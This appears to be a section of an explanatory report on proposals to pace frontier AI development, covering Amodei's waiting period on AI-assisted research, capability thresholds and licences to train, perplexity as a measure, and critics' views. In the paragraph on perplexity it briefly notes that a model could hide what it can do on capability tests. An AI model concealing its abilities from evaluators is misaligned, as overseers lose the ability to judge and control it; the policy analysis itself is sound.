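In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five parts. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed private firms would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. A waiting period would limit how fast AI improves AI,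 and an agency could stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

### The speed limit on self-improvement

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in research on future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei said the 14-day wait could get longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

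A 90-day wait would usually delay the next model by less than 90 days, because the company can continue its research with the old model. Let *k* be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does research that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model, so the wait delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
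|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

This makes the rule attractive when its supporters and opponents disagree about the facts. If each new model adds little to research, as Naam's estimates suggest, the wait sets a company back only a few days. If recursive self-improvement takes off, it sets the company back by almost the full length of the wait. The wait also limits how often a company can hand its research over to a better model. Even if the research took no time, that could happen at most four times a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 times with a 14-day wait.

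*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), calls the 14-day wait almost worthless. Häggström compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He first took Amodei's plan to mean slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is nearer the truth. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous AI is six generations of models away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 90 days would total about 18 months. The longer total is within the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, but only if each wait had its full effect.

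A company could also get around the rule without openly breaking it. It might improve a model in many small steps, none of which counts as a significant advance, or present capabilities research as safety work. Training an agent to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful for research. The evaluators inside the company would have to judge such cases.

Dean Ball objects to a ban on AI-assisted research and has warned against treating such research as a disease. The exemption for safety work addresses part of his objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the research will bring large benefits and sees no reason to delay it.

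### Thresholds and who enforces them

In September Amodei had suggested two ways to limit the pace more generally. A government could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or block models that pass a threshold of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. For example, an agency might let a company train a model with greater hacking ability only after the company showed that its test environments could contain it. A company with good containment could then go ahead immediately, whereas a cap on computing power would slow that company as much as it slowed a careless rival.

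The agency could stop a company from training a model as well as from releasing one. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even if the model posed no imminent danger.

Thresholds require a measurement that companies and officials both trust. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He wants developers to compare their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower when the predictions are better. Perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter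 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the data but lists problems with perplexity as a measure. Companies divide text into pieces differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also covers only pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, it changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the newer model much more capable. An agency that relied on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. It would also need to test particular abilities, but a company can make its model do badly on those tests, or a model can hide what it can do.

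On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their reason for wanting a limit even on perfectly aligned AI: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

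Both companies' proposals use thresholds, but Parekh points out that OpenAI's has no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement. That proposal would therefore leave each company with the same incentive to race as in the game above, unless the companies found another way to hold one another to the standard.

Amodei names an enforcer, but officials may still have little to act on. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the five parts but doubts that the first three, as described, would make much difference. Leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, and he sees no obvious way to stop a reluctant company from writing an empty risk report. He adds that companies have not given evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

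### The costs of slowing down

A slower pace could delay benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later, and he expects AI to make it possible to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and that a slowdown delays this by one year. By the expected-value reasoning described earlier, the slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody can estimate such a small change.

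The harm from delaying training also depends on how quickly people adopt AI. If a hospital would take five years to adopt a new diagnostic system anyway, a three-month delay in training may not change the adoption date at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, so a short training delay should seem less harmful to them than to someone who expects better models to lead quickly to cures. They would also expect the delay to improve safety less, because they think the dangers depend mostly on how people use AI.

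Slower development could also concentrate power. OpenAI has written that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed. A company that keeps its best model to itself has an advantage over everyone else, and a training licence could keep out new competitors. A waiting period for frontier companies alone would instead give smaller companies time to catch up, and they would come under the same rule once they reached the frontier.

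President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, InfoCom reports. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed them by 45 days for each new model, they would lose six months of that lead over four generations. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because slower American progress would then leave them less to copy.

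Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and guarding model weights more closely. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies more room to be careful. But he also wants a safety agreement with China, which may be less willing to sign one if its companies are losing access to chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the United States has ways to manage the problem.

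Many critics suspect commercial motives. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's proposal in June came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called the frontier "a word that sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November essay, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much. A commercial interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is why governments should not let the companies define which advances count or choose who checks them.

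### Pacing under the normal technology view

Kapoor and Narayanan published their criteria for extraordinary interventions in May 2026, before any of this year's pacing proposals, so applying the criteria to those proposals is an inference. Under the criteria, the speed limit on self-improvement and a licensing law aimed at loss of control would both be precautionary, but easier to justify than a ban on open-weight models.

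The speed limit also does fairly well on Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness test, because it does little harm if their thesis is right and has most of its effect if recursive self-improvement proves them wrong. They could still object that any such rule creates an agency with an interest in extending its powers.

A power to block training is harder to reconcile with their view. They consider licences to train models extraordinary, and an agency that could forbid a training run before any imminent danger would have much the same power. They might accept it for a company whose AI agents had already broken into someone else's computers, because the agency would be responding to a demonstrated failure. Voluntary pauses don't raise these questions because the government doesn't impose them.

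### Helping people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on the speed of adoption, which they think governments can increase. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that clear rules helped electronic signatures and drones spread. A 2000 US law gave electronic signatures and records the same legal standing as paper ones, which helped businesses trust online contracts. A similar law for AI might specify when a hospital may rely on a system's reading of a scan and who is responsible if the reading is wrong.

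They also want governments to pay for things that make AI more useful but that private companies tend to neglect because everyone shares the benefit. One is teaching workers, such as clerks and nurses, to tell when a system's answer needs checking. Another is open data. If a city publishes its records in a usable form, a small firm can build a tool without first negotiating for access. A more reliable electricity grid would also help firms use AI, but it would help companies train new models too. Improving the grid to speed up adoption could therefore speed up training, and anyone who wants to slow training would need a separate rule for it.

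Governments should be more careful when they adopt AI themselves, because people often cannot switch to another provider. New York City released a chatbot to answer business owners' questions, and it told some of them to break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor blame inadequate testing and warn that such failures make citizens lose trust in their government. They think waiting too long is also dangerous, because private companies may take over basic public functions and run them with less accountability. A city could start with a tool that drafts answers for its staff to check, and let it answer the public directly only after the staff stop finding serious errors.
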